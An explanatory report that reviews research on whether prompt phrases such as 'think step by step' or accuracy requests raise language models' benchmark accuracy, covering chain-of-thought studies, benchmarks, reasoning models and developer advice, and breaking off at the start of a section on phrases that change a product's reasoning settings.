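# Whether prompt phrases such as "think step by step" or "check the facts" make language models more accurate

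## The phrases, the models and how accuracy is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a user's text, which is called the prompt. Many users add a short phrase to the prompt in the hope of a more accurate reply. The best known is "think step by step"; others include "check the facts" and "don't make anything up". Researchers have measured the effect of "think step by step" since 2022, and their results conflict. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, cite one finding that written reasoning helps large models and hurts small ones, and a later finding that it is most helpful to models that do not reason unless asked, which are often older or smaller.

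### How a model writes a reply

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes the procedure as a loop. The model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. In the textbook's example, after the text "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model will probably start with "Charles", and "Darwin" then becomes the most likely next token.

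A model predicts each token from the text so far, which includes the prompt, so an added phrase changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow it. This can make some kinds of reply more likely, such as a longer reply, a more cautious one or one that includes a calculation. The phrase does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. A chatbot told to "check the facts" can consult outside sources only if its operator has connected it to a search tool or something similar.

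The text so far also includes what the model has already written of its reply, so a calculation or explanation can affect the answer only if the model writes it before the answer.

The same prompt can yield different replies, mainly because the program draws each token at random from the probabilities. With the probabilities above, about a third of the replies would continue with "the" where the most common reply has "all", and the texts would diverge from there. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token. Replies can differ even then, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to an enormous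 number and then subtracting that number gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers handle many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the program picks.

### The phrases

A step-by-step phrase asks the model to reason in writing. The usual wording, "Let's think step by step", comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which reported the first experiment on it. Earlier researchers had obtained written reasoning by putting several worked examples into the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. A prompt without examples is zero-shot, so researchers call using the phrase without examples zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

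A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. In one problem from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model must work out how many each person eats. A model that replies "6" has given a direct answer, without written reasoning. A model that first writes that four times two is eight dozen, that eight dozen is 96, and that 96 divided by 16 is 6 has given a chain of thought. Each intermediate result becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. Before anyone had tested the phrase "think step by step", Cobbe and colleagues trained a small model on such problems. It solved 20.6% of them when it wrote out the steps, but 5.2% when it was trained to give only the answer.

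To test a step-by-step phrase, researchers compare the answers a model gives with the phrase to its direct answers. They get direct answers either by asking for the answer alone or by writing the start of the answer for the model and stopping its output after a few words.

Developers train some models, called reasoning models, to reason at length before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. They often do this by giving the model problems whose answers a program can check and rewarding it when its final answer is right. OpenAI released an early example, o1-preview, in September 2024. Ariel and colleagues report that by late 2026 the flagship models of three leading developers reasoned by default, and users could no longer turn reasoning off.

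The other family of phrases, accuracy requests, asks the model to be accurate or not to make things up. These requests are meant to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Chatbots generally put a hidden instruction, the system prompt, ahead of the user's text. It often contains an accuracy request already, so a user who adds "be accurate" may be repeating one. For example, the short sample system prompt that Jurafsky and Martin print includes the sentence "Answer concisely and correctly."

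A prompt can give the model permission to abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". This makes scoring harder, because accuracy treats an abstention the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, but with permission to abstain it gives 57 correct answers, 23 wrong ones and 20 abstentions. Its accuracy falls from 60% to 57%, but the user gets 17 fewer wrong answers. Whether the phrase helped depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

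A checking request asks the model to verify an answer, either before giving it or in a second message afterwards. Researchers have built longer procedures on the same idea. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Self-Refine, in which a program prompts a model for a first answer, then for feedback on that answer, then for an improved version. In another, self-verification, the model takes its own conclusion as given, works back towards the original question and compares the two. Typing "check your answer" is a much simpler request, and when it comes before the answer, the check may just be a chain of thought. Any gain in accuracy could then come mostly from the extra reasoning rather than from checking.

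### The benchmarks

Researchers measure accuracy with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Six benchmarks recur in the studies of these phrases.

- GSM8K holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems like the one about Beth's cookies, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues thought that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one.
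- MATH holds 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gave 20 of them to a few university students; one who disliked mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Many later studies use a subset of 500 problems, MATH-500.
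- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level, with 14,042 test questions by the count in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). In the original paper, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), online workers without special training scored 34.5%.
- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at the level of a doctoral student. As *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains, they are the hardest of a set of 448: both expert checkers answered them correctly and most skilled non-experts, who could search the web, did not.
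- CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, had online workers write its 12,247 multiple-choice questions.
- BIG-Bench Hard collects 23 varied tasks of logic, language and general reasoning on which, when its makers chose them, no model had beaten the average human rater. It has 6,511 questions, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Some studies, among them *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025), count 27 tasks because they list versions of the same puzzle separately.

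The same score means different things on these benchmarks because some are easier to guess. Random guessing earns 25% on GPQA Diamond, which offers four options per question, and almost 0% on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), 8 of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard allow only two answers, so guessing earns about 50% on those.

### Accuracy and gain

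Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The gain from a phrase is the difference that the phrase makes to it:

gain = accuracy with the phrase − accuracy without the phrase

This report gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, or "points". If a model answers 10 of 100 questions correctly without the phrase and 15 with it, the gain is 5 points. The relative increase is 50%, because 5 is half of 10. A model that goes from 80% to 85% also gains 5 points, but its relative increase is about 6%. Relative figures therefore look most impressive when the model started with low accuracy. A claim that "accuracy improved by 30%" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 10% to 40%.

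Research papers report accuracy gains both in percentage points and as relative increases. Hendrycks and colleagues compared models of different sizes on MATH and listed "+28%", labeled as relative, for a model that scored 6.9%. The smallest model scored 5.4%, so the difference was 1.5 points. Kojima and colleagues reported that the step-by-step phrase raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, a gain of 30.3 points, or 291% in relative terms.

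A model may answer the same question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, so researchers also have to decide how often it must be right for the question to count as correct. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, put each GPQA Diamond question 100 times to GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from OpenAI. On the same replies, GPT-4o beat random guessing by 5.1 points when all 100 answers to a question had to be right, by 11.1 points when at least 90 did, and by 21.7 points when at least 51 did.

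The choice of standard can also decide whether a change of prompt appears to matter. In that study, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8.6 points under the strictest standard and by 1.5 points under the most lenient when the prompt no longer told it how to format its answer. The smaller figure is too uncertain to count as an effect, because its 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) ran from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 4.5.

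Much of that uncertainty comes from the number of questions. For a model that gets half of them right, the usual margin of error is about 7 points either way on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 3 points on 1,000 questions and less than 1 point on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Asking the same questions with and without a phrase narrows the margin of error for the gain, but a gain of 2 or 3 points on GPQA Diamond is still hard to distinguish from chance.

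A single question is an even less reliable test of a phrase. Meincke and colleagues compared prompts that began "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". In the most extreme cases among the 198 questions, the choice of opening changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Accuracy over the whole benchmark did not differ significantly between the two openings.

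### Three views of the step-by-step phrase

One view is that "think step by step" makes models more accurate, at least on problems that take several steps, because they write out their reasoning before they answer. Another is that the phrase helped the models of 2022 but adds little to newer ones, which write out their reasoning whether or not the user asks. A third is that the reported gains do not replicate, meaning that they shrink or disappear when researchers test them again with new data, models or questions.

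## The case that "think step by step" makes models more accurate

Supporters of this view cite experiments in which the phrase raised accuracy by tens of percentage points, and an explanation of why written reasoning should have that effect. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues tested the phrase on 12 benchmarks, mainly with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

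### The first experiment

Kojima and colleagues prompted the model twice for each question. The first prompt gave the question followed by "Let's think step by step" as the start of the answer, and the model continued from there. The second prompt repeated that text and the model's reasoning, then added the start of a conclusion, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A program took the first number the model wrote next. For comparison, the researchers put "The answer (arabic numerals) is" directly after the question, so the model had to give a number without any reasoning. They also repeated most of the tests with the plainer ending "The answer is" in both conditions.

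| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy without the phrase | Accuracy with it | Gain (points) | Gain with the plainer ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Flip | Does a coin still show heads after four people flip it or leave it? | 12.8% | 91.4% | 78.6 | 34.0 |
| MultiArith | Word problems with several steps | 17.7% | 78.7% | 61.0 | 56.6 |
| Last Letter | Join the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% | 57.4 | not tested |
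| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that combine several facts | 12.7% | 54.8% | 42.1 | −2.0 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 10.4% | 40.7% | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| Shuffled Objects | Where do three objects end up after several swaps? | 31.3% | 52.4% | 21.1 | 23.2 |
| Date Understanding | Work out a date from a short text | 49.3% | 67.5% | 18.2 | 28.2 |
| AQuA-RAT | Multiple-choice algebra | 22.4% | 33.5% | 11.1 | 9.5 |
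| SingleEq | Easier word problems | 74.6% | 78.0% | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| SVAMP | Word problems | 58.8% | 62.1% | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| AddSub | Easier word problems | 72.2% | 69.6% | −2.6 | −2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 68.8% | 64.6% | −4.2 | −8.6 |

The gains on GSM8K and MultiArith hardly depended on the ending, but the gain on StrategyQA did. Guessing yes or no would get about half of those questions right, so a score of 12.7% probably means that many replies contained no "yes" or "no" for the program to find. With the plainer ending, the model scored 54.3% without the phrase and slightly lower with it. The same problem inflated the gain on Coin Flip, but the phrase still added 34 points with the plainer ending.

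The phrase made little difference on SingleEq and AddSub. Kojima and colleagues expected this because those problems don't need several steps. On CommonsenseQA, the phrase lowered accuracy. The model's reasoning was often sensible, but it sometimes chose several options. When asked what a person needs to get in shape, it chose exercise, muscle tone and sweat, but only exercise counted as correct.

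The phrase also raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. It did not work on small models. As models grew, accuracy climbed steeply with the phrase but stayed nearly flat without it.

### The wording of the phrase

Kojima and colleagues then compared 16 openings on MultiArith. Some encouraged reasoning, some discouraged or misdirected it, and some were unrelated to the question.

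| Opening of the answer | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's think about this logically." | 74.5% |
| "Let's think like a detective step by step." | 70.3% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | 18.7% |
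| No phrase | 17.7% |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | 17.5% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |
| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | 9.3% |

This table is good evidence that the gain came from the reasoning rather than the extra words. Every opening that prompted reasoning raised accuracy by at least 28 points, while no irrelevant opening raised it. The word "First," did nearly as well as the full sentence, presumably because a text that begins that way usually goes on to a second step.

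MultiArith is also one of the 12 benchmarks, so if the researchers chose their wording by its score there, the 61-point gain is a little too high. The error can't be large, because the four best openings scored within 7 points of one another. The researchers used the same sentence on the other 11 benchmarks.

Earlier in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues had used worked examples for the same purpose. That method is more accurate but takes more preparation. Kojima and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 solved 48.7% of GSM8K with eight worked examples and 40.7% with the phrase. With eight examples that gave only the answers, it solved 15.6%, so most of the benefit came from the written steps. The examples also had to suit the task. When the researchers gave the model worked examples from CommonsenseQA and then asked MultiArith questions, it got 27.0% right, compared with 78.7% with the phrase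 and no examples.

### Why written steps can help

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer computes each token by passing the text through a stack of layers, each of which works on the results of the layer below. Each model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do one after another before it produces a token.

A model might be asked how many pencils are left after a school buys 14 boxes of 36 pencils and gives 25 pencils to each of 17 classes.

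If the model has to answer directly, it must multiply 14 by 36, multiply 17 by 25 and subtract one result from the other in a single pass through its layers. If it can't, it will still write a number, probably one that looks plausible for this kind of problem.

If the model reasons in writing, it can start with "14 × 36 = 504", which takes one multiplication. It can make that step easier by first writing that 14 × 30 is 420 and 14 × 6 is 84. Next it writes "17 × 25 = 425". With both results in the text, it only has to subtract 425 from 504 to get 79. The model has replaced one long calculation with three short ones, and it uses at least one separate full pass through the layers for each.

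Longer reasoning spares the model hard calculations but gives it more chances to make a mistake. If the model wrongly writes 494 in the first step, it will subtract correctly and still get the wrong answer, 69.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument precise. Without written steps, a transformer's number of layers limits how many calculations it can do in sequence. With T written steps, it can do up to T. The paper proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and T written steps can compute anything that a Boolean circuit of size T can. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT operations, and its size is the number of operations in it.

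Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, in which the model adds numbers and keeps the remainder after a division. A computer can do this in parallel, by adding separate groups of numbers and combining the totals, and a one-layer transformer solved the simplest version without written steps. The other three tasks seem to require working in order. One of them, composing permutations, is like following several objects through a long series of swaps, where each object's position depends on the earlier swaps. On these three tasks, transformers that didn't write out the steps needed a great many layers or failed altogether, while those that wrote them out succeeded with only a few.

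*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer's abilities also depend on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the length, about 10 steps for an input of 1,000 tokens, the transformer gains very little. With about as many steps as input tokens, it can simulate any finite-state machine, a simple device that reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a single state. Such a machine can solve the Coin Flip task using two states, heads and tails.

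Both papers rely on standard conjectures in complexity theory to claim that transformers can't solve some of these problems without written steps. They also describe what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, which training may not find. The limits apply to problems that keep getting longer. A large model may well have enough layers to solve the pencil problem directly, in which case the phrase would not help.

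### Whether the content of the steps matters

Written reasoning also gives a model more computing time, because the model makes another pass through its layers for every token. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this extra time alone improves accuracy, using a 175-billion-parameter model at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks, replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and asked for the answer. The dots did not raise accuracy on any benchmark and slightly lowered it on two.

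The same researchers interfered with the reasoning in other ways. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asked what share of the population owns at least four. The model correctly reasoned that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model used the changed number instead of the one in the question. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

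The model relied on its reasoning much more for some sets of questions than for others. On AQuA-RAT, removing the reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers, and the reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, the largest gain of the eight sets. On three sets of school science questions, removing it changed fewer than 10% of the answers. Heavier reliance did not always bring a larger gain, as the model relied heavily on its reasoning for LogiQA, a set of logic questions, but gained only 1 point there. When Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same, so the gains did not come from the exact phrasing of the steps.

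Later work found that meaningless tokens, such as dots, can sometimes help. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use them on problems whose parts it can work on in parallel, if its training data are suitable. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that some newer large models do so on small problems without any special training. With filler between the question and the answer, DeepSeek V3 solved 61% of a set of short equation problems, up from 31%. Extra computing time can therefore account for some of the gain in current models. It does not explain the 2022 results well, because an irrelevant sentence did not improve text-davinci-002's accuracy.

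### The search for better phrases

If wording matters this much, a computer might find a better phrase than a person would. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search at Google DeepMind that used two models. One proposed phrases, and the other answered questions with each phrase placed at the start of its answer or beside the question. The program showed the first model the 20 best phrases so far with their scores, plus three sample questions, and asked for eight new phrases. It repeated this up to 200 times.

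The best-known phrase the search produced is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, a Google model called PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of the GSM8K test questions, compared with 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no phrase. "Break this down." did almost as well, at 79.9%, so there is little reason to credit the words "take a deep breath" for the improvement.

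The search scored phrases on about 260 of GSM8K's training questions and used none of the test questions. But Yang and colleagues then reported the phrase with the highest *test* accuracy from each search, which makes its score look better than it would on new questions. Benchmarks not used in the search give a fairer check. On MultiArith, the "deep breath" phrase scored 95.3% against 85.7% for the ordinary phrase, and on AQuA-RAT it scored 54.3% against 44.9%. The advantage of about 9 points on PaLM 2-L therefore looks real.

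It did not carry over fully to another model. The researchers ran the search again on text-bison, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. It solved 56.8% of GSM8K with no phrase, 64.4% with the ordinary one and 68.5% with the best phrase from the search, "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:". In a later test, summarised in *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025), the search method depended strongly on the model, and smaller models had trouble learning from a long record of earlier attempts.

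Small changes in wording had large and unpredictable effects on PaLM 2-L's accuracy. It scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together.", but only 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines the two. A different score after a slight change of phrase is therefore little evidence about whether reasoning helps.

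### Adding an expert role

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent gains, up to 44 points, in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They told 20 models to think step by step as an expert, such as a mathematician, physician or software developer, and tested them on seven benchmarks. They placed the role before the question, after it or on both sides, and compared the results with those from the question alone and from the question plus "Let's think step by step".

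That figure comes from one model on one benchmark. Gemma3-12b, a small Google model, scored 23.2% on AQuA-RAT with the ordinary phrase and 67.3% with its best role prompt. AQuA-RAT has five options per question, so 23.2% is close to guessing. But the same model with the same phrase solved 85.2% of GSM8K, and a model that good at arithmetic is unlikely to be guessing at algebra. More likely, the scoring program, which looked for a letter from A to E, misread many of its replies, and the role prompt changed how the model laid out its answer. Khan and colleagues did not analyse the errors in depth, so this is a conjecture.

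Their other gains have a selection problem. The main tables list only the best role and position for each model and benchmark, and the researchers picked these by their scores on the test questions. For the 15 models with freely downloadable parameters, they tried two roles in three positions and compared these six prompts with two baselines. If the wording had no effect and chance alone separated the eight scores, one of the six role prompts would come first about 75% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that role prompts beat the better baseline in about two-thirds of cases, which is no more than chance would produce.

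On GSM8K, the best role prompt beat the ordinary phrase by a median of about half a point across the 20 models, even though this selection favoured it. The study's baselines are more informative because selection did not affect them. The ordinary phrase added 8.1 points on GSM8K for Mistral-7b, a small model that scored 34.3% without it, but less than half a point for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which scored 88.6% without it.

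## The case that newer models no longer need the phrase

On GSM8K, the phrase helped Mistral-7b but made almost no difference to GPT-4o. People who think newer models no longer need the phrase attribute such differences to training. In 2022, models often gave only an answer unless the prompt led them to write out the steps. Developers have since trained models on large numbers of worked solutions, so models now tend to start a maths problem with the first step even if the user doesn't ask for steps. These newer models, like reasoning models, would work through the problem without the phrase.

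If this explanation is right, a model's age matters less than whether it reasons without being told to. The phrase should still help a recent model that tends to answer directly, but it should do almost nothing for a reasoning model.

GSM8K is a weak test of this because GPT-4o already solved most of the problems without the phrase, which left it less room to improve than harder questions would.

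### Results on hard science questions

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. This was the second of their Prompting Science Reports. They put each question 25 times to each of eight models under three prompts:

- The direct prompt was "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer."
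- The step-by-step prompt was "Think step by step."
- The default prompt was the question alone, without even an instruction on how to format the answer.

All five non-reasoning models had higher average accuracy with the step-by-step prompt than with the direct one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant.

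The three reasoning models changed much less. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gained 2.9 and 3.1 points, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. Changes this small are near the limit of what this benchmark can detect.

Under the default prompt, which gave no instructions, most models wrote a short chain of thought before answering. Meincke and colleagues concluded that asking such models to think step by step had little effect. Few users tell a model not to think, so most would see smaller gains than those reported above.

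The phrase also made the models slower. Non-reasoning models took 5 to 15 seconds longer per request than when they answered directly, an increase of 35% to 600%. Reasoning models took 10 to 20 seconds longer, an increase of 20% to 80%, and their accuracy improved by about 3 points at best.

### Average accuracy and consistency

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest gain in average accuracy from thinking step by step, but the number of questions it answered correctly on all 25 attempts fell significantly. An example with two questions shows how both can happen.

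| | Direct answer | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 25 of 25 attempts right | 24 of 25 |
| Hard question | 0 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 68% |
| Questions right on every attempt | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The phrase greatly improves accuracy on the hard question but leads to one mistake on the easy one. Average accuracy rises by 18 points, but the share of questions that the model always gets right falls from half to none.

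Rare mistakes sharply lower a score based on consistency. A model that is right 99% of the time on a question will get all 25 attempts right only about 78% of the time. A chain of thought gives the model more chances to make a mistake, so even a small risk of error on easy questions can lower this score a lot.

Meincke and colleagues found this pattern in three of the five non-reasoning models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell the most, by 17.2 points, or about 34 of the 198 questions. GPT-4o's score did not change significantly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by 10.1 points. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by 13.1 points when all 25 answers had to be right and by 7.1 points when 90% had to be. The only significant gain for a reasoning model under any of these standards was 5.6 points for o4-mini, when a simple majority of right answers was enough.

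For someone who asks a question once, average accuracy is the relevant score, because it is the chance that the reply is right. Consistency matters more to a company that runs the same kind of easy request thousands of times and checks few of the results, so a phrase that raises average accuracy but makes the replies less consistent could be a bad choice for it.

### Models with and without built-in reasoning

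Meincke and colleagues used a single benchmark, GPQA Diamond, and tested only one phrase in detail. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, ran a much broader comparison at IBM. They collected about 4,300 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks in science, medicine, mathematics and industrial engineering, and scored 480,927 answers. Each model answered each question once per prompt, at temperature 0.

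They compared eight ways of prompting, including a plain request for the letter of the answer. They tested all eight on eight models that ran without built-in reasoning, from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families, and on four downloadable reasoning models (two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss and two of Alibaba's Qwen3). The gains in the table are relative to the plain request.

| Prompt | Gain without built-in reasoning (points) | Gain with it (points) |
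|---|---|---|
| Invent three similar problems, solve them, then answer | 4.69 | −0.37 |
| Gather information, make a plan, answer step by step | 4.61 | −0.51 |
| "Let me think step by step." | 4.41 | −0.14 |
| The same, as a reliability engineer | 4.25 | −0.50 |
| The same, with step-by-step inductive reasoning | 3.92 | −0.17 |
| Question repeated several times | −1.15 | −0.39 |
| Write a background document, then answer from it | −1.09 | −2.95 |

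Without built-in reasoning, each of the five prompts that asked for reasoning added about 4 points, with no significant differences among them. The step-by-step phrase beat the plain request in 59 of the 80 pairings of a model with a benchmark. With built-in reasoning, the phrase did better in 21 of 40 pairings and worse in 16, and its average effect was practically zero. The only significant effect in that group came from having the model write a background document, which lowered accuracy, probably because the model sometimes relied on errors in its own document.

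Preet and colleagues suggest that all five reasoning prompts work in the same way, by getting the model to work towards an answer instead of answering at once. The prompts would therefore make no difference to a model that already does this. Repeating the question made the prompt much longer without asking for reasoning, and it did not help, which supports this explanation.

The models that gained from the phrase include Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025. This fits the idea that built-in reasoning, rather than age, decides whether the phrase helps. But the two groups contain different models, and the reasoning models were already much stronger, scoring 70.8% against 48.3% with the plain request. Testing each model with and without its built-in reasoning would give a cleaner comparison.

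Preet and colleagues compared two commercial models with reasoning on and off, using only the plain request, and checked in the logs that "off" produced no reasoning tokens. With reasoning on, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose 12.74 points, from 61.20% to 73.94%, on the same 4,348 questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rose about 2 points, from 68.11% to 70.22%, on 3,569 questions. Built-in reasoning can therefore raise accuracy far more than any phrase in the table, but the gain depends on the model. The researchers did not try the step-by-step phrase on GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, so it is unclear how much of the 12.74-point gain a user could have recovered by typing it.

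Scoring details could have distorted even this careful study. The prompt that asks for three practice problems also asks for an answer to each, in the same format as the final answer. The scoring program took the last answer in the reply. If it had taken the first, that prompt's accuracy on the models without built-in reasoning would have dropped from 52.96% to 22.50%, making it by far the worst prompt in the table instead of the best.

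### Older and newer versions

Comparing successive models from one developer is a more direct way to test whether the phrase helps newer models less. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) did this for programming in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*. They asked each model in three pairs to write 195 Python functions from real open-source projects, then ran the projects' tests on the results. They repeated every prompt three times.

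Rudyk and colleagues used the step-by-step phrase "Think carefully and logically, explaining your answer step by step." They also tried adding two examples of what the function should return, and a longer prompt that combined the phrase with two correct explanations and two deliberately scrambled ones. They reported relative changes, but the table converts their counts into points, averaged over the three runs.

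| Model | Tasks passed without additions (of 195) | Gain from the phrase | Gain from two examples | Gain from the phrase with right and wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | −0.5 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o (newer) | 82.7 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −1.2 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (newer) | 72.7 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Mistral Large (newer) | 79.3 | −1.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

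Only Mistral 7B did better with the phrase. The other five models got one to three fewer tasks right with it, but repeated runs of the same prompt often differed by as much. The Mistral pair is the only one in which the phrase clearly stopped helping, but Mistral Large has about 123 billion parameters and Mistral 7B about 7 billion, so the change could come from size as easily as from newer training. The GPT pair cannot show that newer models stopped needing it, because the phrase did not help the older model either.

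The examples also had mixed results. They helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 Turbo, helped Mistral Large slightly more than Mistral 7B, and went from harmful to mildly helpful in the Qwen pair. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the effects of prompting techniques change differently over time in each family of models. That is a fair reading, but their figures are weak evidence about the step-by-step phrase in particular, because none of the six models was a reasoning model and the prompt asked for the function before the explanation. A model that writes the code first cannot use an explanation that follows it.

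The study repeated part of an earlier one by Khojah and colleagues. On the same 195 tasks, with nothing added to the prompt, GPT-4o passed 47.7% in the earlier study and 42.3% in the newer one. This unexplained difference of 5.4 points is larger than any effect of the phrase in the table.

The evidence that training can replace part of a prompt is clearer in mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested worked examples on GSM8K and MATH. Eight examples significantly improved the accuracy of older models such as Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. They did not improve the accuracy of recent models such as Qwen2.5, whether the examples came from the benchmark's training questions or a stronger model wrote the solutions. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" made almost no difference.

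This experiment shows that worked examples became unnecessary, but it doesn't show the same for the phrase, because every prompt included "Please reason step by step". Cheng and colleagues also found that common scoring programs had rated prompts without examples too low. The models put their answer in a box, as the prompt asked, but the programs took the last number in the reply, which sometimes came after the box.

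### What developers advise

When OpenAI first sold reasoning models alongside ordinary ones, it advised users to prompt the two differently. The technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI told users to avoid "think step by step" with its o-series reasoning models because these had learned chains of thought in training. OpenAI now lists *Reasoning best practices*, its guide comparing the two kinds of model, among its documents on older products.

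The newer advice is broader and discourages dictating a procedure, such as "first read the file, then list the errors, then fix them". For GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, OpenAI recommends describing the desired result and avoiding step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, a manual page for its programming tool Claude Code, similarly advises users of its Fable models to describe the outcome and let the model plan the steps. A user who types "think step by step" dictates no procedure, so this advice doesn't imply that the phrase is harmful. It does reflect the same belief, that the model will now work out the steps for itself.

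These are recommendations rather than experimental results. The advice has some weight because developers know how they trained their models, and it agrees with the small effects that Meincke and colleagues and Preet and colleagues measured in reasoning models.

Users also have fewer chances to get a reply without reasoning. Preet and colleagues found no setting that turned reasoning off in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they requested no reasoning from the original GPT-5, it still reasoned on 18.2% of the questions, using an average of 1,369 reasoning tokens on those. Users of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and of the current flagship models that Ariel and colleagues describe, can influence how much the model reasons but cannot turn reasoning off.

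### Phrases that change how much a product computes

The software around a model can also search the prompt for certain words and, when it finds them, change a setting that controls how long the model reasons.

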